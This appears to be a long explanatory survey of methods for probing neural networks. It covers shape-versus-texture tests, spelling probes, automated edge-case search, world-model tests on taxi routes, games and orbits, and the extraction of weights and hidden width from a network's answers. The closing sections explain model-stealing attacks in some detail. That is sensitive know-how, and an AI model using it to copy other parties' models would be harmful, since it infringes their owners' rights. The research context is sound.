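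When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The human score of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect which cue people could make out. In an earlier test by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still often named the shape. The researchers concluded that people find shape hard to ignore, but illegible textures would produce the same result. People had recognised almost all the texture images when shown them alone, so the difficulty arose when the algorithm combined them with shapes.

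Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Half the categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and half have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with agreement of 0.98 and 0.80. Kim and colleagues score a model by where it ranks the correct category among all classes. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. They report the average score for each cue and the ratio of the two averages.

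On this test, texture accounts for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the original cue-conflict images. But the new images present each cue separately, as white outlines on black or as rearranged patches of surface. The test therefore measures how well a model recognises each cue alone, not which cue it follows when they disagree.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised two more objections to the original test. Style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object, so texture fills more of the image than shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons, which are themselves shapes.

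They replaced the conflict with suppression, weakening one cue in an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy remained. Their 800 photographs covered 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw the same images and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

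| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with standard training lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the model depends mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training removed about half of the loss, and CLIP's results were close to people's in every column, so the original finding doesn't describe newer vision models well.

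The two studies disagree partly because they define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes, so they count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues count small contours as local shape. Both studies agree that a standard ResNet-50 can recognize objects without much of their overall layout, since it kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle.

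The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the operations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape at nearly the same settings. That shuffle also reduced people's accuracy far more than smoothing did. In addition, shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

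Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression test for not fully accounting for fine texture and for relying on ratios. The reliance on ratios matters little here because Burgert and colleagues publish accuracy on the untouched photographs, which ranges from 86% to 97%, so the problem of the 8% and 2% model doesn't arise. Kim and colleagues also compared versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Training meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, but on the suppression test it produced either no clear change or a shift towards texture. This favours REFINED-BIAS only if the training had its intended effect, which is uncertain.

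In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of suppression on one scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean)

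If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage is 0.4, because J has lost 40% of its value. The researchers varied the strength of blurring, which mainly removes texture, and of warping, which bends the image to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping. This is the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' result and suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

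The reversal may not be due to the matching, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both operations. Before matching, they tried only one pair of settings, and four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blurring than to warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% under blurring and 72% under warping. Blurring also weakens outlines, so some of its effect could come from lost shape.

One weakness of the damage scale is that Jiang and colleagues fitted it, keeping up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 clean images they then used to measure damage. With so many dimensions and so few images, a method can separate the categories partly by chance, and some of the measured damage may be the loss of that chance separation. A stronger design would fit the scale on other images, or match the operations by how much they reduce people's accuracy.

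### What a preference under conflict means

An invented classifier shows why conflict tests and suppression tests can give different answers. It adds 2 points to a category if the shape matches and 3 if the texture matches, and every category that matches neither gets 1 point. Given a cat with an elephant's skin, it gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2, so texture wins every conflict and the conflict test gives a shape score of zero. Given an ordinary cat, it gives "cat" 5 points. "Cat" still gets 2 points without the texture and 3 without the shape, both more than the 1 point for any other category, so the classifier keeps all its accuracy when either cue is removed.

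"Prefers texture under conflict" means that texture decides the output when both cues are present at those strengths and disagree. It doesn't mean that the model needs texture to recognise ordinary images, or that it ignores shape. A suppression test measures more directly whether the model needs texture, but accuracy can stay the same even when a model normally uses the missing cue, as the invented classifier shows. Neither test shows whether shape can be decoded from the model's activations. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which shape information remained in the middle layers even when it did not determine the output.

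The evidence suggests that ResNet-50 with standard training relies more on local detail than on overall layout, and it follows texture in most of the original conflicts. Whether it relies more on texture or on local shape in ordinary photographs remains unclear, because the answer has changed with the choice of operations.

### Misspelled words

Spelling questions are edge cases for language models because a model receives tokens instead of letters. A common word may be a single token, and the token's number doesn't show how the word is spelled. The model can count the word's letters only if it learned the spelling in training.

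Suppose a model correctly answers that "accommodate" contains two m's. It may have worked this out from the input tokens or recalled a fact about the dictionary word. The misspelling "accomodate", which has one m, distinguishes the two explanations. A model that recalls the dictionary spelling will answer two, while a model that works from the input tokens should answer one.

The answer "two" has other possible causes, which need their own controls. The model may have assumed that the user made a typing error and meant the dictionary word, so the investigator should ask about the word exactly as written. The model may also be bad at counting. Writing the word as "a c c o m o d a t e" usually gives each letter its own token. If the model now answers "one", it can count, and the difficulty probably lay in getting from the original tokens to the letters. The investigator should also repeat the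 test with many words, including some whose misspelling adds a letter, because otherwise a model that tends to answer "two" would appear to be recalling spellings.

A current chatbot can avoid the difficulty by listing the letters in its reasoning or running a short program to count them. Its correct answers then show what the whole system can do, so an investigator who wants to know what the model can do in a single step has to switch off tools and written reasoning. Earlier models' failures on spelling questions are weak evidence about a new model, which may have different tokens and more training on such questions.

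### Searching for edge cases automatically

All these edge cases began with a person's guess about what the model might be doing. A program can also search for inputs that produce a chosen behaviour, such as an even split between two categories or a confident mistake. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that limits this search to realistic images, because altering an image without that limit tends to produce unnatural pictures that reveal little about the model's typical behaviour.

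The method needs a generator, a program that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The generator also defines how likely each image is, written p(x). If f(x) is the classifier's probability for some category and t is the target, the search favours images with a high value of

p(x) × exp(−(f(x) − t)² / 2σ²)

The first factor is higher for realistic images, and the second is higher for images close to the target. Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05, so an image that misses the target by 0.05 keeps 61% of its weight, and one that misses by 0.20 keeps 0.03%. The program starts from one image and makes many small random changes, usually keeping those that raise the value. This version needs only the classifier's probabilities. For some datasets, Booth and colleagues used a faster version that follows the slope of f(x), which normally requires access to the classifier's weights.

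To find confident mistakes, Booth and colleagues used a generator that never produces the target category, so any image the classifier confidently puts in that category must be misclassified. In one example found this way, a classifier was 97.1% confident that a computer-drawn scene contained a sphere, although the scene held only cubes and cylinders. A map of influential pixels highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed it, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%. This counterfactual edit showed that the cylinder had caused the mistake.

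The researchers compared the method with looking through existing test images. Among 10,000 handwritten digits, the classifier was split between two digits on only 12, which covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. The method found examples for 38 pairs. The classifier also made 84 apparent mistakes with at least 85% confidence. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that 60 were mislabelled in the dataset, so a theory of the classifier's errors based on all 84 would mostly have explained labelling mistakes.

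The ambiguous digits came from a generator that tends to produce blurry images. With a sharper generator, the search rarely found any. The search itself might have been failing, so Booth and colleagues tested it on another classifier, trained to be unsure about every digit, and it succeeded on all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the original classifier is seldom unsure about realistic digits. Many of the ambiguous examples may therefore reflect how it handles blurry images more than how it handles ordinary handwriting.

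Finding no bad examples is weaker evidence than finding some, because the generator may not cover the images that the model handles badly. The method also works only when the generator makes each image from a short list of numbers. Booth and colleagues warn that users might trust a model too much because the search found no bad examples.

An ambiguous input may not distinguish between two explanations. If an investigator can write each explanation as a program that predicts the model's answer, searching for realistic inputs on which the programs disagree is more direct. Other searches look for inputs at which a single neuron switches on or off, which can reveal information about the weights.

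### Checking an edge case before interpreting it

1. Write down the answer that each explanation predicts before running the model. If the predictions are the same, choose another input.
2. Test each cue alone on the target model. A model that can't recognise a texture by itself can't show a preference for it.
3. Ask several people to identify every cue in the finished input, and report both their accuracy and their agreement.
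4. Vary the strength of each cue. If a slightly fainter texture reverses the result, report the preference together with the strength at which it holds.
5. Run inputs that went through the same processing but contain no conflict. The 80 repainted images whose shape and texture matched could serve this purpose. If the model fails on those too, the processing may be the cause.
6. Allow the model its full range of answers, and count those that match neither explanation. Report the rate for each cue beside any ratio.
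7. Try the test on a model whose strategy is already known, such as one trained to use a single cue. A test that gives the wrong result there needs repair.
8. Build a second set of inputs by a different method, and check the labels by hand.

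## Testing whether a model tracks the state of a world

A claim such as "this model has a map of the city" covers thousands of facts, because a map specifies every junction and every street between them. No single edge case can settle the claim, but an investigator can test it from outside because a map determines which sequences of moves are possible.

The method suits a world with a finite number of states, in which each legal move leads from one state to exactly one other. Computer scientists call this a deterministic finite automaton. Here is one with four junctions and three two-way streets:

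```
A       B
|       |
C ----- D
```

A driver starts at A and can go north (N), south (S), east (E) or west (W) wherever there is a street. A history is the list of moves so far. For example, the history SEN leads from A through C and D to B.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, makes it possible to identify states without seeing the map. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. C allows N or E, and D allows N or W, so a single move can tell them apart. A and B both allow only S, but S then E is legal from A and illegal from B, so telling them apart takes two moves. If two junctions allowed the same continuations, however long, they would count as one state, and no test based on legal moves could separate them.

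### Compression and distinction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into two tests for models that predict the next move. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each move in the continuation a probability above a threshold, set at 1% in the main experiments.

The compression test uses two histories that reach the same state. The pair fails if the model accepts any continuation after one history but not after the other. The distinction test uses two histories that reach different states, and the continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts only after the first history. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts only after the first history that are also legal only after the first.

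Suppose a model of the four-junction grid uses only the last two moves and accepts any move that could be legal after them. The moves NS could end at C or at D, so after NS the model accepts N, E and W.

| Test | First history | Second history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | SNS reaches C, model accepts N, E, W | SEW reaches C, model accepts N, E | Fails, because the model accepts W after only one history |
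| Distinction | SN reaches A, model accepts S | SEN reaches B, model accepts S | SE should separate them, but the model accepts it after both, so recall is 0 |
| Distinction | SNS reaches C, model accepts N, E, W | SEN reaches B, model accepts S | N and E should separate them, and the model separates them by N, E and W, so recall is 2/2 and precision 2/3 |

If the model gives the highest probability after NS to N, which is legal at both C and D, its top prediction is always legal. A test that checked only the top prediction would give this model 100%.

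Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

A real model allows far too many continuations to check them all, so an investigator has to sample:

1. Write down the reference world, including what counts as a state. For a taxi with a destination, the state is the current junction together with the destination.
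2. Pick a state at random and generate two different histories of the same length that reach it.
3. Sample continuations from the model after the first history, and check the probability of every move in them after the second.
4. Repeat with pairs of different states for the distinction test.
5. Report the scores at several lengths of continuation and several minimum probabilities.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

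Vafa and colleagues tested transformers on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The table shows their results. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with a random legal one that still allowed the taxi to reach its destination.

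| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Top prediction is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
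| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

On ordinary trips, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, but replacing one move in ten ruined nearly all its routes. The random-walk model did far better. It also had the most data, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the traffic model was trained on ten times as many routes as the first model, and had many more parameters, without doing any better. Random walks cover many more ways of reaching the same junction.

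The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers checked continuations of one move, but 50% on the full test, because a pair passes only if every move in all 30 sampled continuations meets the minimum probability. Suppose a model has a 0.04% chance of failing each check, independently of the others. Continuations of one move require 30 checks, so the pass rate is 0.9996³⁰, or 99%. Continuations of 60 moves require 1,800 checks, which lowers the pass rate to 0.9996¹⁸⁰⁰, or 49%. Real errors are not independent, but a score of 50% is compatible with a very low error rate per move.

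The score also depends on the minimum probability. In a smaller run with the minimum at 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted almost anything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every setting. No setting gives perfect scores, but at 0.01% the model looks much closer to having a map than it does from the headline figure.

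### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. The random-walk model's map contained impossible streets, including some that would need flyovers above others. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much more accurate. This ruled out random slips as the explanation, but the model could still have a good map and sometimes lose track of where it is.

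In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found evidence for this second explanation inside the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current junction from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of junctions. A probe also identified the junction at the other end of a street 89.2% of the time when tested at junctions left out of its training. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different junction, the model's next move usually suited the new position, so the model uses this information.

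The errors mostly came from long rides. As a ride goes on and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current junction weakens and signals for other junctions interfere with it. Situations at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides used to build the map.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The activations identified the correct junction at the end of both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. They also kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. So the model often represented the two histories as reaching the same place, and the disagreement arose during the continuation.

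Losing track of position explains only part of the low compression score, since strengthening the signal for the correct junction after every move raised it only from 0.52 to 0.69. For the two models trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence agrees with the output tests. The researchers could reliably read the current junction for only 13% of junctions in one model and 17% in the other. The output tests were therefore right about which model had learned the most, but it was a mistake to infer from the random-walk model's faulty routes that its map was faulty. A failed compression test shows that the outputs depend on how the taxi reached the junction, but not whether the fault lies in the map, in tracking the position or in choosing a route.

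Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model trained on the same random walks to predict both the next move and its own next internal state. The map drawn from its routes was closer to the real one. But in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small models, this training raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.56.

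### Othello and chess

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and different openings can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing Othello models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The two had scored similarly on earlier tests, which checked whether predicted moves were legal and whether a probe could read the board from activations. But the synthetic model scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 for recall on the distinction test, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27.

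The championship model might also score low because it imitates champions, who avoid bad moves. It may give a legal but bad move less than 1% probability, and the test would count that move as rejected. As Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, training on strong games doesn't teach a model to separate illegal moves from poor ones. The detour test is better evidence because it counts the illegal moves a model makes. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

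Balogh and Jelasity avoid the minimum probability. In their chess test, an opponent plays only legal moves but chooses them to provoke an illegal reply. The test also works for worlds too complex to describe with a finite automaton. All 24 of their models made illegal moves. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made one in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the model ranked highest, in 67% against random moves and in 97% against the most effective opponent. One illegal move proves that a model doesn't always follow the rules, but the rate depends so heavily on the opponent that it means little unless the investigator also describes how the opponent chose its moves.

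### What a model learns from a few examples

The compression and distinction tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a model generalises when it learns something new. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess one way rather than another. A model that represents its world in terms of junctions should generalise from one junction to another.

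On the four-junction grid, an investigator would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on a few histories with their labels. The copy then labels new histories. The investigator repeats this with fresh random labels and a fresh copy each time, and asks which histories tend to get the same answer:

respect for state = P(same answer | same state)

separation of states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

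If SNS and SEW, which both reach C, often get different answers, the model does not respect state. If SN and SEN nearly always get the same answer, it treats A and B as one place. Both scores are necessary because a model that gives every history the same label respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each and rescaled the scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They call the procedure an inductive bias probe, although it does not involve reading activations. It requires either fine-tuning access or a model that can learn from examples in its prompt.

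A transformer trained on Othello games made legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for respect and 0.62 for separation. The Othello training did not improve either score, since an untrained transformer fitted to the same small datasets scored 0.71 for respect and 0.84 for separation.

Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on that. When the researchers trained both transformers to predict which player had more discs on the board, the one with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The Othello training must have given the first transformer something useful for working out the board. Predicting random labels is an unusual task because two nearly identical boards can get opposite labels, so a model can do badly on it even if it has a good deal of information about the board.

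The researchers also looked for what the model was tracking instead. The model's separation score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal next moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, so it tended to group boards by their legal moves. This may mean that it tracked the board coarsely rather than tracking something else. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, which stored junctions with the same legal moves as similar vectors but could still distinguish nearly all of them.

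### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known result from the inductive bias probe comes from a transformer with 109 million parameters, which Vafa and colleagues trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions (20 billion tokens). The model predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

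In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and fitted a copy of the model to each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The next experiment tested one quantity directly, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

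F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a simple predictor that received the true state, the program found Newton's law all five times.

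That predictor shows that the examples were enough for a learner that already had the state, but the transformer had to work out the state from positions. The five formulas also don't necessarily mean that the model applied five different laws, because a search for formulas will return something odd whenever the predictions are poor. The results better support the conclusion that training on orbits did not prepare this model to learn about forces from a few examples.

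### The choice of reference world

A model can fail a test for Newton's world because it has learned a different description that predicts orbits equally well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that two features of the original experiment made the model unlikely to learn Newton's description. First, the experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated token, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. In the released model, the best straight-line readout of a coordinate from its token vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate accurate distances or forces.

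The second feature was the long history available to the model. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one, but a model that sees many positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make the models more stable, and tested what they could read from the activations.

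| Positions the model could see | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately, so it had little need to calculate forces. An investigator who tested only for Newton's state would have judged the model a failure, even though it would have passed a test for Kepler's ellipses.

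This reply used a simpler simulation, with one planet and a fixed gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Its evidence comes from linear probes, which show only that the information can be decoded. Liu and colleagues did not show that their models would pass the inductive bias probe. Still, their result is a good reason to test at least two reference worlds before concluding that a model tracks none. Vafa and colleagues list having to specify a world in advance as a limitation.

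### Large language models

Nearly all these models were small and learned a single task, so their failures may not carry over to large general-purpose models. The tests are also harder to run on large models, because many companies don't provide their models' probabilities, and a model that reasons in writing can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning.

Vafa and colleagues adapted their tests to text by asking models whether a new statement was consistent with earlier ones about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases, even though each case involved just five new statements.

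The 2025 paper on inductive bias also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path with 10 of 450 force values filled in, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The test used five solar systems per model and no fine-tuning, so it was much weaker than the full probe.

A more informative experiment defined a new world in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to positions on a hidden line or grid and gave models a long list of moves between neighbouring words. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and the models had to apply it to another word. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had some success on lines, but their accuracy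 fell sharply on grids.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the rule was too hard for the two Gemini models by giving them the coordinates of every word. Both then scored at or near 100%, so the difficulty lay in working out the layout or in using it. In smaller models with published weights, the activations came to reflect the layout, but the models often failed to use it in their answers. All the models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The control with stated coordinates is worth copying in similar tests, because without it an investigator can't tell a model that lacks a map of the layout from one that can't follow the rule.

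## What a network's answers reveal about its size and weights

When a network is small and its outputs are precise, an investigator can calculate most of its weights from its answers. This is far from possible for large language models, but their output probabilities can still reveal the number of entries in their internal vectors. In both cases, the investigator cannot learn some facts about the network, because changing them would not change any answer.

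### One neuron

In many networks, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and returns zero if the total is negative. This rule, written max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The simplest network that uses it has one input and one neuron:

f(x) = a × max(0, wx + b)

With a = 2, w = 3 and b = −6, the one-neuron network f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b) outputs zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An investigator who can't see the weights but asks for f(0), f(1), f(3) and f(4) gets 0, 0, 6 and 12. The line through the first two points meets the line through the last two at x = 2. If the investigator knows that the network has only one neuron, these four values are enough to work out the whole function.

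Queries aren't enough to work out a network's weights. For a network that computes a × max(0, wx + b), with w positive, they reveal the position of the bend, −b/w, and the slope after it, a × w, but not a and w separately. Multiplying w and b by any positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves every answer unchanged. For example, a = 6, w = 1 and b = −2 give the same function as a = 3, w = 2 and b = −4.

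Every ReLU neuron in a larger network allows the same rescaling. Neurons in a layer can also swap places, as long as their weights move with them, so a layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10¹³ equivalent orderings. Changes like these, which alter the weights but not the network's outputs, are called symmetries. Researchers therefore count a recovery as successful if the weights match after rescaling and reordering.

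### Reading weights from bends

With several inputs, the slopes on either side of a bend reveal a neuron's weights. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 6) + 5 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 10)

The first neuron switches on at the point (2, 0) as x₁ increases, while the second is active on both sides. Across this point, the slope in the x₁ direction rises from 5 to 11 and the slope in the x₂ direction falls from 5 to 3. The second neuron adds 5 to all four slopes, so subtracting each earlier slope from the later one cancels its contribution. The changes are 6 and −2, so the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1.

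The bend a neuron makes in the output doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, a neuron active for positive z and one active for negative z differ only by a straight line, so they bend in the same place by the same amount. Finding the sign takes a further test, such as moving z slightly up and down while holding the other neurons fixed, because the output changes only on the active side.

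*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes a procedure for recovering a whole network from its answers. A program tries inputs along random lines and looks for points where the slope of the output changes suddenly. It works out the first layer's weights from these points, then uses that layer to study the next. In the largest test, it recovered a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, or 100,480 weights, in under an hour with about three million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003, on any input.

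This required ideal conditions. The network used only ReLU neurons, and the investigator knew its layout, could submit any numbers as inputs and received the raw output, calculated to 64-bit precision. The network's training data is unclear. The 2020 abstract describes it as trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, say that all the 2020 tests used networks trained on random data. They recovered a network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, in 98 minutes.

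Depth makes recovery much harder. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer can grow to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which is enough to spoil the third unless the program refines its estimates along the way. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST or on small colour photographs. For the photograph network, the copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

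A few missing weights can affect a network's output on many inputs. In one set of tests, the program attacked each layer of the MNIST network, given perfect knowledge of the earlier layers. It recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect an output and missed 19. About 26% of inputs depended on at least one of those 19, so the percentage of weights recovered is a poor measure of how well a copy will behave.

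This method could not recover eight of the missing weights. If neuron A feeds neuron B but is always off at the points where B switches, those points carry no information about the weight from A to B, although that weight affects the output wherever both neurons are on. Doubling the number of switching points cut the other 11 missing weights to 5 but recovered none of these eight.

### When only the label is visible

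Many classifiers return only a label, such as "cat", without scores. Bends are still visible in the boundary between two labels. Suppose a network returns "cat" whenever x₂ is greater than 2 × max(0, x₁ − 1). The boundary is flat until x₁ = 1 and then rises with a slope of 2. An investigator can find a point on the boundary by starting with two inputs that get different labels and repeatedly testing the midpoint.

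*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reported the first practical recoveries of networks from hard labels alone, but the work required limited them to networks with few neurons. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) described a method whose queries and computing time grow polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputed that estimate, which assumed that every neuron is on about half the time. A neuron that is always on never produces the bend that the method relies on.

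The last two papers left open whether label-only recovery would work on a trained deep network without information from inside it. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) showed that it can. The attack recovered four networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on digits or pictures of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. Even 5 billion is nearly 1,800 times the number of queries the 2020 attack used on a network with seven times as many weights, although that network had only one hidden layer.

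Ito and colleagues tested the copies on random noise, not images of digits or clothing, and left out neurons that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. These neurons could be active much more often on real images, so agreement on noise doesn't show how well the copies match the original networks on the task those networks learned.

Labels also leave out information that scores include. Doubling all the logits changes the network's confidence but never the top label, so no number of labels could distinguish the doubled network from the original. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, doubling raises the top answer's probability from 67% to 87%.

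### Why logits reveal a language model's width

None of these methods works on a large language model. Its inputs are tokens, which nobody can change by a tiny amount, and it contains attention and other parts that the methods can't handle. It is also vastly larger than the networks they work on, and its outputs are less precise.

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation, h, by a fixed matrix, W, to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number of entries in h is the model's width, typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary often has 100,000 tokens or more. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) pointed out that having a width smaller than the vocabulary restricts the sets of probabilities a model can express. The same restriction lets an outsider measure the width.

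Take a model with a width of 2 and four tokens. If the activation is (p, q), let the logits be p, q, p + q and p − q. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Activation (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| Third | (3, −1) | 3, −1, 2, 4 |

The third set of logits is twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt will also give some combination of the first two sets, because two numbers determine all four logits. The rank of the collection, which is the number of independent vectors in it, therefore never exceeds 2, however many prompts the investigator tries. The investigator can thus learn the width from the logits without seeing the activations.

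Log probabilities work almost as well. They equal the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, and subtracting each vector's average removes that constant. In real data, rounding errors keep the vectors from being exact combinations of one another, so investigators calculate singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction.

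The rank gives a minimum for the model's width, and equals it only if the activations spread out in every available direction. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 but gave a rank of 757, because its activations effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. The gap can be much larger. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model with a width of 64 that gave a rank of 40. Its activations traced a curved surface that had only eight dimensions but needed 40 to contain it, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it.

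The width doesn't determine the matrix either. In the four-token model, replace the activation (p, q) with (p − q, q), and call its entries r and s. The logits are now r + s, s, r + 2s and r. For the first prompt, r and s are both 1, so the logits are still 2, 1, 3 and 1. Because different matrices and activations can produce the same outputs, an investigator can recover W only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

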